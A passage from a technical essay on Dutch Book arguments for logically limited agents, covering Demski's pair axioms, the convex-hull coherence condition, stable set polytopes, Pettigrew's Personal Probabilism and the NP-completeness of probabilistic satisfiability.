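In classical probability, the price of ¬A must be 0 because P(A) + P(¬A) can't exceed 1. Here that follows only if S also contains {A, ¬A}. The third axiom then gives 1 + P(¬A) = P(A ∨ ¬A), and since no price is above 1, P(¬A) = 0. Someone might try to do without the extra entry by pointing out that {¬A} is the same set as {¬A, ¬A}, so the third axiom already applies to it. But this only gives 2P(¬A) = P(¬A ∨ ¬A) ≤ 1. The agent can keep its price of 0.3 by posting 0.6 on the redundant disjunction. (Demski's example of an impossible record, with one contradiction in A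 and another in ¬A, needs this same reading. It forces the price of A to be at most 0.5, while the second axiom sets it at 1. Without it, a price of 1 on A satisfies the axioms even for that record.)

Next, let A, B and C be "N is divisible by 2", "N is divisible by 3" and "N is not divisible by 6", where N is the enormous number from the first section. S contains only the fact that the three are contradictory together. Only the bounds apply, so the agent may price each sentence at 0.9. The bookie sells it all three bets for 2.7. At most two of them pay, so the agent loses at least 0.7. At prices of 1, which the axioms also allow, it would lose at least 1.

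The search can also find much larger sets. The digit of π must be between 0 and 9, so S may record a contradiction in the set of ten sentences ¬D0 to ¬D9. The agent may still price all ten at 1, pay 10 for the bets and get back at most 9.

Each of these packages relies on one entry, so the single-constraint bookie, the weakest of the three, can use them. The pair axioms therefore fail even against that bookie.

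The full-record bookie can also exploit an agent when every entry is a pair. Suppose S records contradictions in {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. The agent prices A, B and C at 0.4 each and the three disjunctions of two at 0.8 each. These prices satisfy every equation and bound. But at most one of A, B and C is true, so a bookie who sells the agent bets on all three sentences for a total of 1.2 pays out at most 1, and the agent loses at least 0.2. The single-constraint bookie can't use this package, because any one entry leaves open a world in which two of the sentences are true and the agent collects 2.

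The loss grows with the number of alternatives. If S records all 45 pairs of digit sentences as contradictory, the agent may price each digit sentence at 0.5 and each disjunction of two at 1. It then pays 5 for bets on all ten digits, which together return at most 1. A price of 0.1 on each digit would have been safe, but the axioms allow both prices equally.

Some collections of pairs cause no trouble. Suppose S contains only pairs, and the bookie may combine them all but bets only on the sentences in those pairs and on the disjunctions of the recorded pairs. Draw a dot for each sentence and a line between any two that S records as contradictory. For sentences with no other connections, **the pair axioms are sufficient exactly when the drawing contains no closed loop with an odd number of lines.** (Mathematicians know this as a fact about independent sets in graphs.)

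Pricing every sentence at 0.5 and every recorded disjunction at 1 satisfies the pair axioms, but a bookie can then profit from any odd loop. In a loop of five sentences, at most two are true, since each true sentence makes both its neighbours false. The bookie sells the agent the five bets for 2.5 and pays out at most 2. In any odd loop, fewer than half the sentences are true, so the agent loses at least 0.5.

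If there is no odd loop, we can divide the sentences into two groups so that every line runs from one group to the other. We then pick a number t at random between 0 and 1. We make a sentence in the first group true if its price is above t, and a sentence in the second group true if its price is above 1 − t. Each sentence then has a chance of being true equal to its price. Two contradictory sentences A and B, one from each group, could both be true only if P(A) > t and P(B) > 1 − t, which would put P(A) + P(B) above 1. The axioms forbid this because the sum equals the price of A ∨ B, which is at most 1. The procedure therefore produces only allowed worlds, and the chance of each world is its weight in the hull theorem.

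"The digit is 7" contradicts both "the digit is even" and "the digit is less than 5", but those two don't contradict each other. The drawing is therefore two lines that meet at a point, and the pair axioms are enough. They aren't enough for a list of three or more mutually exclusive answers, because its drawing contains a triangle. People usually want probabilities for such lists.

### What happens to Hacking's theorem

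The three sentences about N also test Hacking's theorem that no bookie who knows only what the agent knows can knowingly beat prices that satisfy the weaker axioms.

Hacking's additivity axiom applies when the agent knows that a conjunction of two sentences is false. An agent who knows that A, B and C are not all true may express this as the knowledge that (A ∧ B) ∧ C is false. The axiom then requires P((A ∧ B) ∨ C) to equal P(A ∧ B) + P(C). An agent who prices A, B and C at 0.9 each can comply by pricing A ∧ B at 0.1 and the disjunction at 1. Classical probability would require a price of at least 0.8 for A ∧ B. But if the agent hasn't noticed how a conjunction relates to its parts, Hacking's axioms don't connect the price of A ∧ B to the prices of A and B, so they allow all of these prices.

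If the bookie who sells the three bets for 2.7 is allowed to start from the agent's facts and do simple arithmetic with them, he knows that he will win, and the theorem is false.

In Hacking's stricter examiner's sense of "know", a bookie who hasn't thought to count how many bets can pay doesn't know that he will win, so he is no counterexample. But if the bookie and the agent have both counted, the bookie knows that he will win while still knowing no more than the agent, so the axioms no longer protect the agent. Its prices still satisfy them, because a fact about three bets doesn't make any further sentence certain or any further pair of sentences incompatible. An agent that knowingly posted losing prices would be strange, but Hacking's axioms, at least as Eells restates them, don't rule it out.

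The theorem does hold if knowledge includes everything that follows by propositional logic from what the agent has found, but Hacking wanted to avoid that assumption. Under it, the agent would know how A ∧ B relates to A and to B, so its prices of 0.9 would break the additivity axiom.

### Why pairs are enough in classical probability

Classical additivity is also a condition on two sentences at a time, yet an agent who satisfies the classical axioms is safe from every finite package of bets. The difference is that classical additivity applies to every incompatible pair, whether or not anyone has noticed the incompatibility. Negri's sentences, for example, include everything that can be built from the basic ones, so additivity also covers larger sets of sentences by applying to pairs of longer sentences.

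Disjunctions do this for mutually exclusive alternatives. Suppose A₁ to A_k are mutually exclusive, and S contains these k − 1 entries:

- {A₁, A₂}
- {A₁ ∨ A₂, A₃}
- {A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ A₃, A₄}
- and so on, up to {A₁ ∨ … ∨ A_{k−1}, A_k}.

The first entry gives P(A₁ ∨ A₂) = P(A₁) + P(A₂). If the price of the disjunction of the first i sentences is the sum of their prices, the next entry extends this to i + 1 sentences. By induction, this holds for all k sentences. Their disjunction costs at most 1, so their prices sum to at most 1.

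For the three sentences priced at 0.4, adding the entry {A ∨ B, C} to S is enough to rule out those prices, because the agent would have to post 1.2 on (A ∨ B) ∨ C, which the first axiom forbids. For the digits of π, nine entries chained in this way constrain the prices more than all 45 pairs do. If S also lists the single sentence ¬(D0 ∨ … ∨ D9) as a contradiction, the ten prices must sum to exactly 1, and the agent is then safe from any package of bets on the ten digits.

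If D0 and D1 each contradict D2, it follows immediately that D0 ∨ D1 contradicts D2, but the agent in Demski's model doesn't make this inference automatically. The entry goes into S only if the agent runs a search on that particular set.

A contradictory set like {A, B, C}, where any two sentences can be true together, takes more work. Conjunction reduces it to the pair {A ∧ B, C}, but the agent also has to connect the price of A ∧ B to the prices of A and B. Let E be the sentence (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B), which is equivalent to A. Six entries are enough.

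| Contradictory set recorded in S | What the pair axioms then require |
|---|---|
| {A ∧ B, C} | P(A ∧ B) + P(C) ≤ 1 |
| {A ∧ ¬B, B} | P(A ∧ ¬B) + P(B) ≤ 1 |
| {A ∧ B, A ∧ ¬B} | P(A ∧ B) + P(A ∧ ¬B) = P(E) |
| {A, ¬E} | P(A) + P(¬E) ≤ 1 |
| {E, ¬E} | P(E) + P(¬E) = P(E ∨ ¬E) |
| {¬(E ∨ ¬E)} | P(E ∨ ¬E) = 1 |

The last three rows give P(A) ≤ P(E). Adding the first two rows and substituting the third gives P(E) + P(B) + P(C) ≤ 2. So P(A) + P(B) + P(C) ≤ 2, which rules out pricing all three at 0.9. No package of bets on A, B and C alone can now guarantee the agent a loss, because the convex hull of the seven remaining worlds is the cube with one corner cut off along the plane where the three prices sum to 2.

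Only the first of the six entries concerns N. The other five are true of any two sentences A and B, so they add no information about arithmetic. The agent needs them only to make its prices for A, B and A ∧ B consistent with each other.

The same method handles a contradictory set of k sentences, where k is greater than 2. It replaces the first two sentences with their conjunction, repeats this until only two sentences are left, and records that pair as contradictory. At each replacement, the five general entries for the two sentences ensure that their prices sum to at most 1 more than the price of their conjunction. The k original prices must therefore sum to at most k − 1. This takes 5(k − 2) + 1 entries in total, so the ten sentences from ¬D0 to ¬D9 need 41 entries instead of one.

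### Closing the record

These repairs work only for particular packages. To make the agent safe from the full-record bookie on every sentence the bookie might choose, S has to be closed under propositional logic. A row of the truth table for the basic sentences that appear in the bets or in S is allowed if no entry in S rules it out. S is closed if, among the sentences built from these basic ones, it records as contradictory each sentence that is true in no allowed row and each pair that is never true together in an allowed row.

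**If S is closed and at least one row is allowed, the pair axioms hold exactly when the full-record bookie has no Dutch Book.**

The proof follows the classical proof by expectation, with an entry in S for each logical fact it uses. Let D be the disjunction of the descriptions of all the allowed rows.

1. The descriptions are mutually exclusive, so a chain of entries like the one for the digits makes their prices add up to P(D). A contradiction in {¬D} makes P(D) equal to 1. The prices of the descriptions can therefore serve as weights.
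2. For each sentence X that the bookie may bet on, let E be the disjunction of the descriptions that make X true. Another chain makes P(E) the sum of their weights.
3. The entries {E, ¬E} and {¬(E ∨ ¬E)} give P(E) = 1 − P(¬E). The entries {X, ¬E} and {¬(X ∨ ¬E)} give P(X) = 1 − P(¬E). So P(X) = P(E). (Demski uses these same four entries to equate two prices in another part of his post.)
4. If no allowed row makes X true, the entry {X, D} gives P(X) + 1 ≤ 1, so P(X) = 0.

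Every price is then the weighted average of its sentence's truth values in the allowed rows, so by the hull theorem there is no Dutch Book. Conversely, the truth values in each allowed row satisfy the axioms, so any weighted average of those rows does too.

An agent can sometimes manage with less than full closure. For bets on the three sentences about N, the general proof uses 25 entries, but six are enough. The missing entries make no difference if the entries in S already impose every restriction that the closed record would place on the prices open to betting. Otherwise, the pair axioms permit some prices that the bookie can exploit.

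The number of rows doubles with each new basic sentence. With 20 basic sentences there can be about a million allowed rows, and the proof could need over 100 million entries to cover 100 bets, many of these entries containing disjunctions with hundreds of thousands of parts.

Garber uses a small language, since a closed record is practical when there are only a handful of basic sentences. Garber's scientist takes only the hypotheses and evidence that matter for the problem, closes them under "and", "or" and "not", and counts every assignment of truth values to the basic sentences as a possible state of the world. A claim such as "hypothesis h entails evidence e" can be one of the basic sentences, so the scientist may price it anywhere between 0 and 1. Garber compares this to using a hand-held calculator rather than building a scientific robot with one language for all of science.

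Garber rejected making coherence relative to what a person knows about logic because he thought it would provide little of the mathematical structure that Bayesians want. This seems right for the pair axioms with an ordinary search record, since an agent can satisfy the axioms and still lose 4 on a single digit of π. But a closed record restores all the structure of classical probability over the allowed rows, without requiring the agent to know any more arithmetic.

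Garber thought that not knowing the least prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. An agent with a closed record can be ignorant of both, since a sentence about a particular prime is basic and stays open until a search settles it. But the agent does need to know its truth tables. It can't share the ignorance of Pettigrew's logic student, because it must price Peirce's Law at 1 before it has drawn up a single row. An agent that wants to use its searches for arithmetic instead of truth tables needs axioms that apply directly to entries about three sentences.

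## Replacing the pair axioms with a sufficient condition

### One inequality for each contradiction

The obvious repair is to give every contradictory set in S its own inequality, whatever its size. If n sentences are contradictory together, at most n − 1 of them are true. An agent could therefore follow this rule:

**For every set of n sentences that S records as contradictory, the prices of those sentences sum to at most n − 1.**

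The agent also keeps every price between 0 and 1 and makes the prices of A and ¬A sum to 1. For the three sentences about the enormous number N, the rule limits their total price to 2, so the agent can no longer price each of them at 0.9. One entry in S now replaces the six that the pair axioms needed.

This rule completely stops the single-constraint bookie. Suppose he picks an entry about the sentences X₁ to Xₙ. The rule makes the n values 1 − P(Xᵢ) sum to at least 1, so arcs of these lengths, laid end to end around a circle of circumference 1, cover the whole circle. If we pick a point on the circle at random and make Xᵢ false when its arc covers that point, at least one sentence is always false, so the combination that the entry rules out never occurs. Each sentence is also true with probability equal to its price, so the prices lie in the convex hull of the worlds that the entry leaves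 open. For example, prices of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 give arcs of length 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and exactly one sentence is false at each point. An entry that contains both A and ¬A needs no proof, since it rules out nothing new.

The full-record bookie can still win by combining entries. The three mutually exclusive sentences priced at 0.4 each satisfy the rule, because any two of them sum to only 0.8, so the earlier package still beats the agent. We could patch this case by also requiring the prices of mutually exclusive sentences to sum to at most 1. The patch doesn't help with these five sentences about the digit of π at place 10³⁰:

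- R1: the digit is 0 or 3
- R2: the digit is 1 or 4
- R3: the digit is 0 or 2
- R4: the digit is 1 or 3
- R5: the digit is 2 or 4

Suppose the sentences R1 to R5 form a ring, with R5 next to R1. Each sentence contradicts its two neighbours and is compatible with the other two, so no three of them are mutually exclusive. Suppose also that S records only these five contradictions and that the agent prices every sentence at 0.45. The prices of any two neighbours sum to 0.9, which satisfies every inequality so far. But at most two of the five sentences can be true, so if the bookie sells the agent all five bets for 2.25, the bets pay out at most 2 and the agent loses at least 0.25.

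A price of 0.4 on each sentence is safe. To show this, give a weight of 0.2 to each of five worlds:

| World | True sentences |
|---|---|
| The digit is 0 | R1 and R3 |
| The digit is 1 | R2 and R4 |
| The digit is 2 | R3 and R5 |
| The digit is 3 | R1 and R4 |
| The digit is 4 | R2 and R5 |

Each sentence is true in two of the five worlds, so its average truth value is 0.4.

### The hull condition

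The table suggests a condition that works for every record. List all the sentences that the agent prices or that appear in S. A world assigns true or false to each sentence on the list and always gives A and ¬A opposite values. It is an allowed world unless it makes every member of some recorded contradictory set true. The condition is:

**There are weights on the allowed worlds, none negative and all summing to 1, such that each sentence's price equals the total weight of the worlds in which it is true.**

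In other words, the prices lie in the convex hull of the allowed worlds. By the hull theorem, if there is at least one allowed world, an agent meets this condition exactly when the full-record bookie has no Dutch Book. This equivalence gives both the ordinary Dutch Book argument and the inverse argument that Demski asked for, and it doesn't require S to be closed under propositional logic.

The worlds have to respect "not" because an entry in S records only that certain sentences are not all true. If A and ¬A could both be false in a world, no record could rule out the world in which every sentence is false, and an agent who priced everything at 0 would count as safe. Once worlds respect "not", a contradiction in the set ¬D0 to ¬D9 means at least one of D0 to D9 is true. A bookie who buys bets on all ten at 0 is then sure to collect at least 1. If the bookie also knows what "and" and "or"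 mean, we can exclude worlds that violate their truth tables.

Prices that meet the hull condition exist exactly when S leaves at least one allowed world, as every genuine record from a consistent theory does. The earlier record with contradictions in {¬A}, {¬B}, {¬C} and {A, B, C} leaves none, so no prices meet the condition, even though prices of 1 on A, B and C satisfy the pair axioms.

Demski wanted axioms, and a claim about weights on worlds may not look like one, so we can restate the hull condition as a rule about sums. Suppose the agent prices the negation of every sentence it prices, and the two prices sum to 1. The prices meet the hull condition exactly when, for every finite list of priced sentences, **the total price is at most the largest number of items on the list that are true in any one allowed world.** A list may repeat a sentence, which corresponds to a larger stake. This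 rule covers the five sentences in the ring, which the n − 1 rule misses because it applies only to lists that consist of a single recorded set.

Williams suggests a similar principle for any logic, called recarving, which requires two sets of sentences to have the same total price if they have the same total truth value in every world. Recarving is too weak to replace the hull condition. It permits the price of 0.45, because no two different sets of sentences from the ring contain the same number of truths in every allowed world.

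### Finding the weights or the bets

To test a list of prices, treat the weights as unknowns. If the agent prices A₁ to Aₙ, the task is to find a number q_w for each allowed world w such that

- q_w ≥ 0 for every w
- the numbers q_w sum to 1
- for each Aᵢ, the sum of q_w V_w(Aᵢ) over all w equals P(Aᵢ).

This is a linear programme, a set of linear equations and inequalities that standard software can solve. A solution proves that the agent is safe. The ring has 11 allowed worlds, in which no sentence, one sentence or two non-neighbouring sentences are true. At prices of 0.45, the weights would have to make the average number of true sentences 2.25, which is impossible because no allowed world has more than two.

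When no weights exist, a second linear programme finds the best package for the bookie. Its unknowns are the stakes r₁ to rₙ, each between −1 and 1, and the guaranteed loss g. The bookie makes g as large as possible while keeping

r₁(P(A₁) − V_w(A₁)) + … + rₙ(P(Aₙ) − V_w(Aₙ)) ≥ g

in every allowed world w. If the largest possible g is 0, there is no Dutch Book. If it is positive, the stakes that achieve it make one. The limit on stakes is necessary because a bookie who has any Dutch Book could otherwise multiply it without end.

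By linear programming duality, the largest g equals the smallest total change to the prices that would make the agent safe. In the ring, unit stakes guarantee a loss of 0.25, and lowering each of the five prices by 0.05, a total change of 0.25, brings them into the hull. The nearest-point recipe in *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* gives the same package with stakes of 0.05 instead of 1.

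The number of worlds can double with each added sentence, so a time-limited agent may be unable to run either programme. A short list of inequalities would be much easier to check, but one would have to be sure that the list was complete.

### When short lists of inequalities are enough

Mathematicians have worked out when this is possible for records that contain only pairs. Their answer uses the same drawings as before, with a dot for each sentence and a line for each recorded contradiction. A *stable set* is a set of dots with no lines between them, so each stable set is the set of true sentences in some allowed world. The hull of these worlds is the *stable set polytope*. *Stable set polytopes and their 1-skeleta* (Aliniaeifard, Benedetti and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of three dots in a row, which has five stable sets: the empty set, each single dot, and the two end dots together.

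*Stable Sets in Graphs* (Grötschel et al., 1988) surveys which inequalities describe this hull. The simplest list requires each price to be between 0 and 1 and the prices of each contradictory pair to sum to at most 1. This list is complete exactly when the drawing is *bipartite*, meaning it has no odd loops. The pair axioms were already enough for bipartite drawings.

We get a longer list by requiring the prices in every *clique*, a group of sentences any two of which contradict each other, to sum to at most 1. This list is complete exactly when the drawing is *perfect*. Suppose we colour the dots so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. We need at least as many colours as there are dots in the largest clique. The drawing is perfect if that many colours are enough, and the same is true of every smaller drawing we get by deleting dots.

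Each colour picks out sentences that can be true together. For example, the sentences about the digit could be A ("it is 3"), B ("it is 5"), C ("it is 8") and D ("it is odd"), with prices 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. S records that A, B and C contradict each other and that C contradicts D. Since every price is a multiple of a quarter, we can make two copies of A, one each of B and C, and three of D, treating copies of the same sentence as contradictory. The clique inequalities ensure that no group of mutually contradictory copies has more than four members, so four colours are enough because the drawing is perfect. One colouring gives the groups {A, D}, {A, D}, {B, D} and {C}. If each group lists the true sentences in one world, giving each world a weight of a quarter reproduces all four prices. The proof in Grötschel et al. uses the same method for any fractional prices on any perfect drawing.

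In 1962, Claude Berge conjectured that a drawing is perfect unless it contains an odd loop of at least five dots with no extra lines between them, or the complement of such a loop, which has lines exactly where the loop has none. Grötschel et al. listed this as unsolved in 1988, but it had been proved by the time of *Convex Hulls of Algebraic Sets* (2010). The five-sentence ring is the smallest drawing that is not perfect.

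Some useful records do give perfect drawings. Suppose each sentence places the output of a program in some range, such as "between 10 and 50", and S records a contradiction between every two ranges that don't overlap. The resulting drawing is the complement of an interval graph, so it is perfect. The agent then only needs to keep the prices of non-overlapping ranges from summing to more than 1. The sentences in the ring don't fit this pattern because "0 or 3" is not a range.

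Another list adds an inequality for each odd loop. The prices of a loop's k sentences may sum to at most (k − 1)/2. For the five-sentence ring this limit is 2, and adding it makes the list complete. Grötschel et al. also describe a way to check loops without listing them all. Once the prices of every contradictory pair sum to at most 1, their method gives the line between A and B a length of 1 − P(A) − P(B) and finds the shortest odd loop. If that loop is shorter than 1, unit bets on its sentences make a Dutch Book, and the agent's guaranteed loss is half the difference. At prices of 0.45, each line in the ring has length 0.1, so the loop has length 0.5 and the agent loses at least 0.25.

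Clique and loop inequalities together are not always enough. Let H be the sentence "the digit is 5 or more", which contradicts all five sentences in the ring, and suppose S records these contradictions too. The agent prices R1 to R5 at 0.4 each and H at 0.2. Each of the largest cliques consists of H and two neighbours, with prices that sum to 1. The prices in the ring sum to 2, and those in a loop of H and four of the other sentences sum to 1.8, so all these inequalities hold. But the bookie can sell the agent one bet on each sentence in the ring and two on H, for a total of 2.4. If H is true, the agent collects 2 from the bets on H and nothing from the others. If H is false, at most two of the other sentences are true, so the agent again collects at most 2. Either way, it loses at least 0.4.

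*Convex Hulls of Algebraic Sets* mentions inequalities for "odd wheels", such as this ring with H at its hub, and for the complements of odd loops. But *Extended formulations, non-negative factorizations and randomized communication protocols* (2011) reports that no complete list is known for arbitrary drawings. An agent can use a short list if it knows that its record has one of the convenient shapes. For other records, it can use these tests to reject some exploitable prices, but prices that pass them all may still be exploitable.

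### Personal Probabilism

Pettigrew has defended the hull condition as a general norm of rationality, called Personal Probabilism. The norm requires a person's degrees of belief to lie in the convex hull of the worlds personally possible for them, meaning the worlds their experience and reasoning haven't yet ruled out. Pettigrew illustrates it with someone who has opinions about A, B and a third sentence, which is in fact A ∨ B. At first this person hasn't noticed how the third sentence relates to the other two, so all eight combinations of truth values are personally possible for them.

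| A | B | A ∨ B | What rules the world out |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | A and B are incompatible |
| True | True | False | The meaning of "or" |
| True | False | True | – |
| True | False | False | The meaning of "or" |
| False | True | True | – |
| False | True | False | The meaning of "or" |
| False | False | True | The meaning of "or" |
| False | False | False | – |

While all eight worlds remain, any prices between 0 and 1 are safe. The person may even price A ∨ B lower than A. Once they notice that the third sentence is the disjunction of the other two, four worlds remain, and the price of A ∨ B must be at least P(A), at least P(B), and at most their sum. If they then learn that A and B are incompatible, three worlds remain, and the price must equal the sum. For example, if A and B are priced at 0.3 each, the price of A ∨ B can be anything from 0 to 1 at first, must lie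 between 0.3 and 0.6 after the first discovery, and must equal 0.6 after the second.

Demski's third axiom requires the last of these conditions whenever S contains {A, B}, so it assumes that the agent already knows what "or" means. Under the hull condition, S can also record that knowledge. The entries {A, ¬(A ∨ B)}, {B, ¬(A ∨ B)} and {¬A, ¬B, A ∨ B} rule out the four worlds that violate the meaning of "or". The pair axioms cannot use the last entry directly because it has three sentences.

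Pettigrew also has an argument for the norm that doesn't involve betting. For a large class of measures of inaccuracy, if someone's degrees of belief are outside the hull, some alternative is closer to the truth in every world that counts. One such measure adds up the squared differences between prices and truth values. Consider the ring again:

| Number of true sentences | Inaccuracy at 0.45 each | Inaccuracy at 0.4 each |
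|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0125 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.1125 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2125 | 1.2 |

The lower prices are more accurate in every allowed world. So even someone who doubts that betting losses reveal anything about rational belief has a reason to accept the hull condition, if they accept this way of measuring accuracy.

### Can anyone violate the condition?

A norm that depends on which worlds a person considers possible may be too easy to satisfy. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, raises this objection to a closely related view of Williams's, which counts the worlds that *might* be actual from the person's point of view. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of a half, snow a half, and "rain or snow" three quarters. If they think that rain and snow exclude each other, they have violated additivity. If they think it might both rain and snow, they haven't, and we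 could equally interpret them this way. Dogramaci argues that it is never correct to call a person irrational when we could just as well credit them with one more possibility. If so, nobody can violate the norm. Even a student who has followed a proof and accepted all its premises could satisfy it while remaining uncertain of the conclusion, since the conclusion might still be false from the student's point of view.

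Pettigrew replies that this argument rests on a confusion between two claims. There may be no sentence of which *everyone* must be certain, because for any sentence there could be someone who hasn't ruled out its falsehood. It doesn't follow that there is someone who needn't be certain of *anything*, let alone that this is true of everyone. Pettigrew has taught logic many times, has both derived (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p) and checked it with truth tables, and so has ruled out every world in which it is false. The process that rules out worlds is separate from the one that sets degrees of belief, so the second could malfunction and leave Pettigrew only 50% confident in the formula, which would violate the norm.

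This shows that violations are possible but not how we could recognise one, which is the difficulty in the case of rain and snow. We need evidence, independent of a person's degrees of belief, about which worlds they have ruled out. Dogramaci advises defenders of the view to look for independent constraints on what a person may consider possible.

Demski's model provides such evidence. The search writes S before the pricing procedure runs, so anyone can read from S which worlds the agent has ruled out. If S records that R1 and R2 are contradictory and the agent prices both at 0.6, it violates the hull condition, and we can't excuse it by supposing that it still considers their conjunction possible. The charge is more serious for an agent that never searches, since an empty record still barely constrains its prices.

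Dogramaci prefers to build on Hacking's axioms, with norms that apply to propositions a person has considered or ought to have considered. These norms depend on what the person is in a position to know. One is that if you can know that exactly one of a set of propositions is true, your degrees of belief in them should sum to 1, which handles the ten digits of π in a single step. Another is that if you can know that A isn't true without B, you should be at least as confident in B as in A. But an agent who has considered only the five sentences in the ring can price each at 0.45 without violating any of Dogramaci's listed norms. Dogramaci expects many more norms of this kind, and the hull condition covers all of them that concern a person's beliefs at a single time.

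### Other logics and infinitely many sentences

So far, every sentence has been either true or false in each world. Williams considers logics with a third truth value, "other". To use the hull theorem, we need a number for each truth value. Williams uses the degree of belief that an omniscient agent would have in a sentence with that value, and calls it the value's *cognitive load*. True sentences have a load of 1 and false ones a load of 0. The load of "other" is 0 if it means neither true nor false, 1 if it means both, and ½ if it means half true. If bets pay out according to these loads, the prices that allow no Dutch Book are the weighted averages of the loads across worlds.

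Paris found that in many such logics a short list of axioms describes the hull. His result applies when all loads are 0 or 1, a conjunction has load 1 exactly when both its parts do, and a disjunction has load 0 exactly when both its parts do. A must also imply B exactly when the load of A is never higher than that of B. The hull then consists of the prices that satisfy the same four axioms as Weatherson's intuitionistic probabilities, with "implies" and "logical truth" as defined in the logic in question.

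Each of these four conditions involves at most two sentences and their combinations, but together they are sufficient because they cover every implication in the logic, known or unknown, and all the worlds respect "and" and "or". Neither is true for an agent with a short record. In Pettigrew's first stage, for example, four of the eight worlds break the rule for "or", so Paris's axioms don't apply, although the hull theorem still does.

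*Nonclassical probability and convex hulls*, by Bradley, reaches a similar result using Gustave Choquet's work on lattices and concludes that only the pattern of implications matters for coherence. Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022), in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, point out an exception. In Symmetric Logic, where "other" means half true, a contradiction can be half true, and there is a world in which every sentence is. No mixture of worlds that give contradictions a load of 0 can reproduce that world. The three philosophers found a complete set of axioms for this logic, which includes an unfamiliar one:

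P(A) = P(B ∧ A) + P(¬B ∧ A) − P(A ∧ ¬A ∧ B ∧ ¬B).

In classical logic the last term is 0, and the axiom says only that A is true either with B or without it.

Infinitely many sentences require a further adjustment, even in classical logic. Let Hₙ again be the sentence "the program halts at step n", and let the agent price H₁ at ½, H₂ at ¼, H₃ at ⅛, and so on. Each world makes at most one of these sentences true, so a mixture of finitely many worlds gives a positive price to only finitely many of them. The agent gives them all positive prices, so its prices are outside the hull. But any finite package involves only finitely many of the sentences, and some finite mixture matches the agent's prices for those, so no finite package is a Dutch Book. Kühr and Mundici's theorem therefore adds to the hull all the prices that mixtures can approximate as closely as we like on every finite list of sentences.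 *Betting on Quantum Objects* derives from it that mixtures of infinitely many worlds, such as the one that gives the agent's prices, are always safe from finite packages.

The enlarged hull also includes the prices 0 on every Hₙ and 1 on "the program halts". These prices are the limit of worlds where the program halts later and later, so no finite package could exploit them. An agent who prices only finitely many sentences doesn't need the adjustment.

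Gil Sanchez and colleagues doubt that the Dutch Books in non-classical logics reveal anything irrational. Milne (2009) notes in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions* that for truth values between 0 and 1, we need bets whose payoffs reflect those values. Suppose a bet pays 12 if x is true, 6 if it is half true and nothing if it is false, and the agent believes x to degree ⅓. The usual argument assumes that 4 is a fair price for this bet. But the expected payoff depends on how likely the agent thinks each truth value is, and a single degree of belief doesn't determine that. An agent certain that x was half true would expect to receive 6.

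They suggest giving each sentence a separate degree of belief for each truth value. An agent that gives a probability of ¼ to x being true and 1/6 to its being half true expects a payoff of 12 × ¼ + 6 × 1/6 = 4, so 4 is its fair price. The Dutch Book argument then works as intended, although it constrains only the expected values. Gil Sanchez and colleagues also consider all-or-nothing bets on a sentence having a particular truth value, which expose more agents to a sure loss. Suppose an agent gives a probability of ¾ to x being true but only ½ to "x or not x" being true. It buys the first bet for 0.75 and sells the second for 0.5. The second bet pays whenever the first does, so the agent loses at least 0.25.

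The objection doesn't affect the hull condition for S. Every sentence is either true or false in each allowed world, so each bet has only two possible payoffs, and P(A) is by definition the price at which the agent will buy or sell.

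## Checking for a Dutch Book with limited computation

The hull condition determines which prices are safe, but with 100 unrelated sentences there are about 10³⁰ worlds to consider. How hard the condition is to apply depends on whether the agent wants to know if a particular package is a Dutch Book or if any Dutch Book exists.

### Checking one package

A package the bookie has proposed is not a Dutch Book if the agent doesn't lose in at least one allowed world. Checking a given world takes arithmetic, but finding one in which the agent doesn't lose may be much harder.

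To see why, take n conjunctions, each made of three basic sentences or their negations, such as p ∧ ¬q ∧ r. The agent prices each conjunction at 1/(n + 1), and the bookie buys a unit bet on every one, for a total of n/(n + 1). If every row of the truth table makes at least one conjunction true, the bookie always collects at least 1 and gains at least 1/(n + 1). If some row makes them all false, he loses everything he paid in that row. So the package is a Dutch Book exactly when the disjunction of the n conjunctions is a tautology.

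Nobody knows a fast method that tests every formula of this form. *NP* is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and *coNP* is the class in which every "no" answer does. The hardest problems in each class are called *complete* for it, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Testing these formulas is coNP-complete, so checking a package is too.

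This example doesn't use S, but a record can be just as hard to handle. An entry for {p, ¬q, r} rules out the rows in which all three sentences are true. With entries of this size, even finding one allowed world is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. If every entry is a single sentence or a pair, fast algorithms can find an allowed world.

### Deciding whether any package exists

In 1986, Nils Nilsson proposed a logic in which sentences have probabilities, which raised the question of when a list of such probabilities is consistent. For example, if A has probability 0.8 and B has 0.3, "if A then B" cannot have 0.6. If an agent used these probabilities as betting prices, a bookie could sell it bets on A and "if A then B" for a total of 1.4 and buy a bet on B from it for 0.3. The agent would pay 1.1 overall and get back at most 1, so it would lose at least 0.1.

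The general problem, *probabilistic satisfiability*, is to decide whether any weights on the rows of the truth table reproduce the given prices of some sentences. This is the same as checking the hull condition. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that the problem is NP-complete.

Checking whether prices are safe from a Dutch Book is in NP because safe prices have a short proof of safety. If some weighting of worlds reproduces m prices, then one does so using at most m + 1 worlds. An agent with 100 prices can therefore prove that they are safe by listing at most 101 worlds and their weights. The problem is at least as hard as satisfiability, which is the special case where every price is 1.

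Deciding whether an agent's prices avoid a Dutch Book remains NP-complete even when every constraint concerns only two sentences, although finding an allowed world is then easy. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show this using the problem of colouring a network with three colours, which is equivalent to fitting exams into three time slots. For each exam and each slot, one sentence states that the exam takes place in that slot. Under S, no exam takes place in two slots, and two exams with a student in common cannot share a slot. The agent prices every sentence at 1/3.

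**These prices are safe from the full-record bookie exactly when a timetable without clashes exists.**

Suppose the prices are safe, so that some weights on the allowed worlds reproduce them. The three prices for each exam sum to 1, and no allowed world puts an exam in two slots, so every world with positive weight puts each exam in exactly one slot. Such a world is a timetable without clashes. Conversely, suppose there is a timetable without clashes. Moving every exam to the next slot, and those in the last slot to the first, gives a second such timetable, and repeating the move gives a third. Giving the three timetables equal weight makes every price 1/3.

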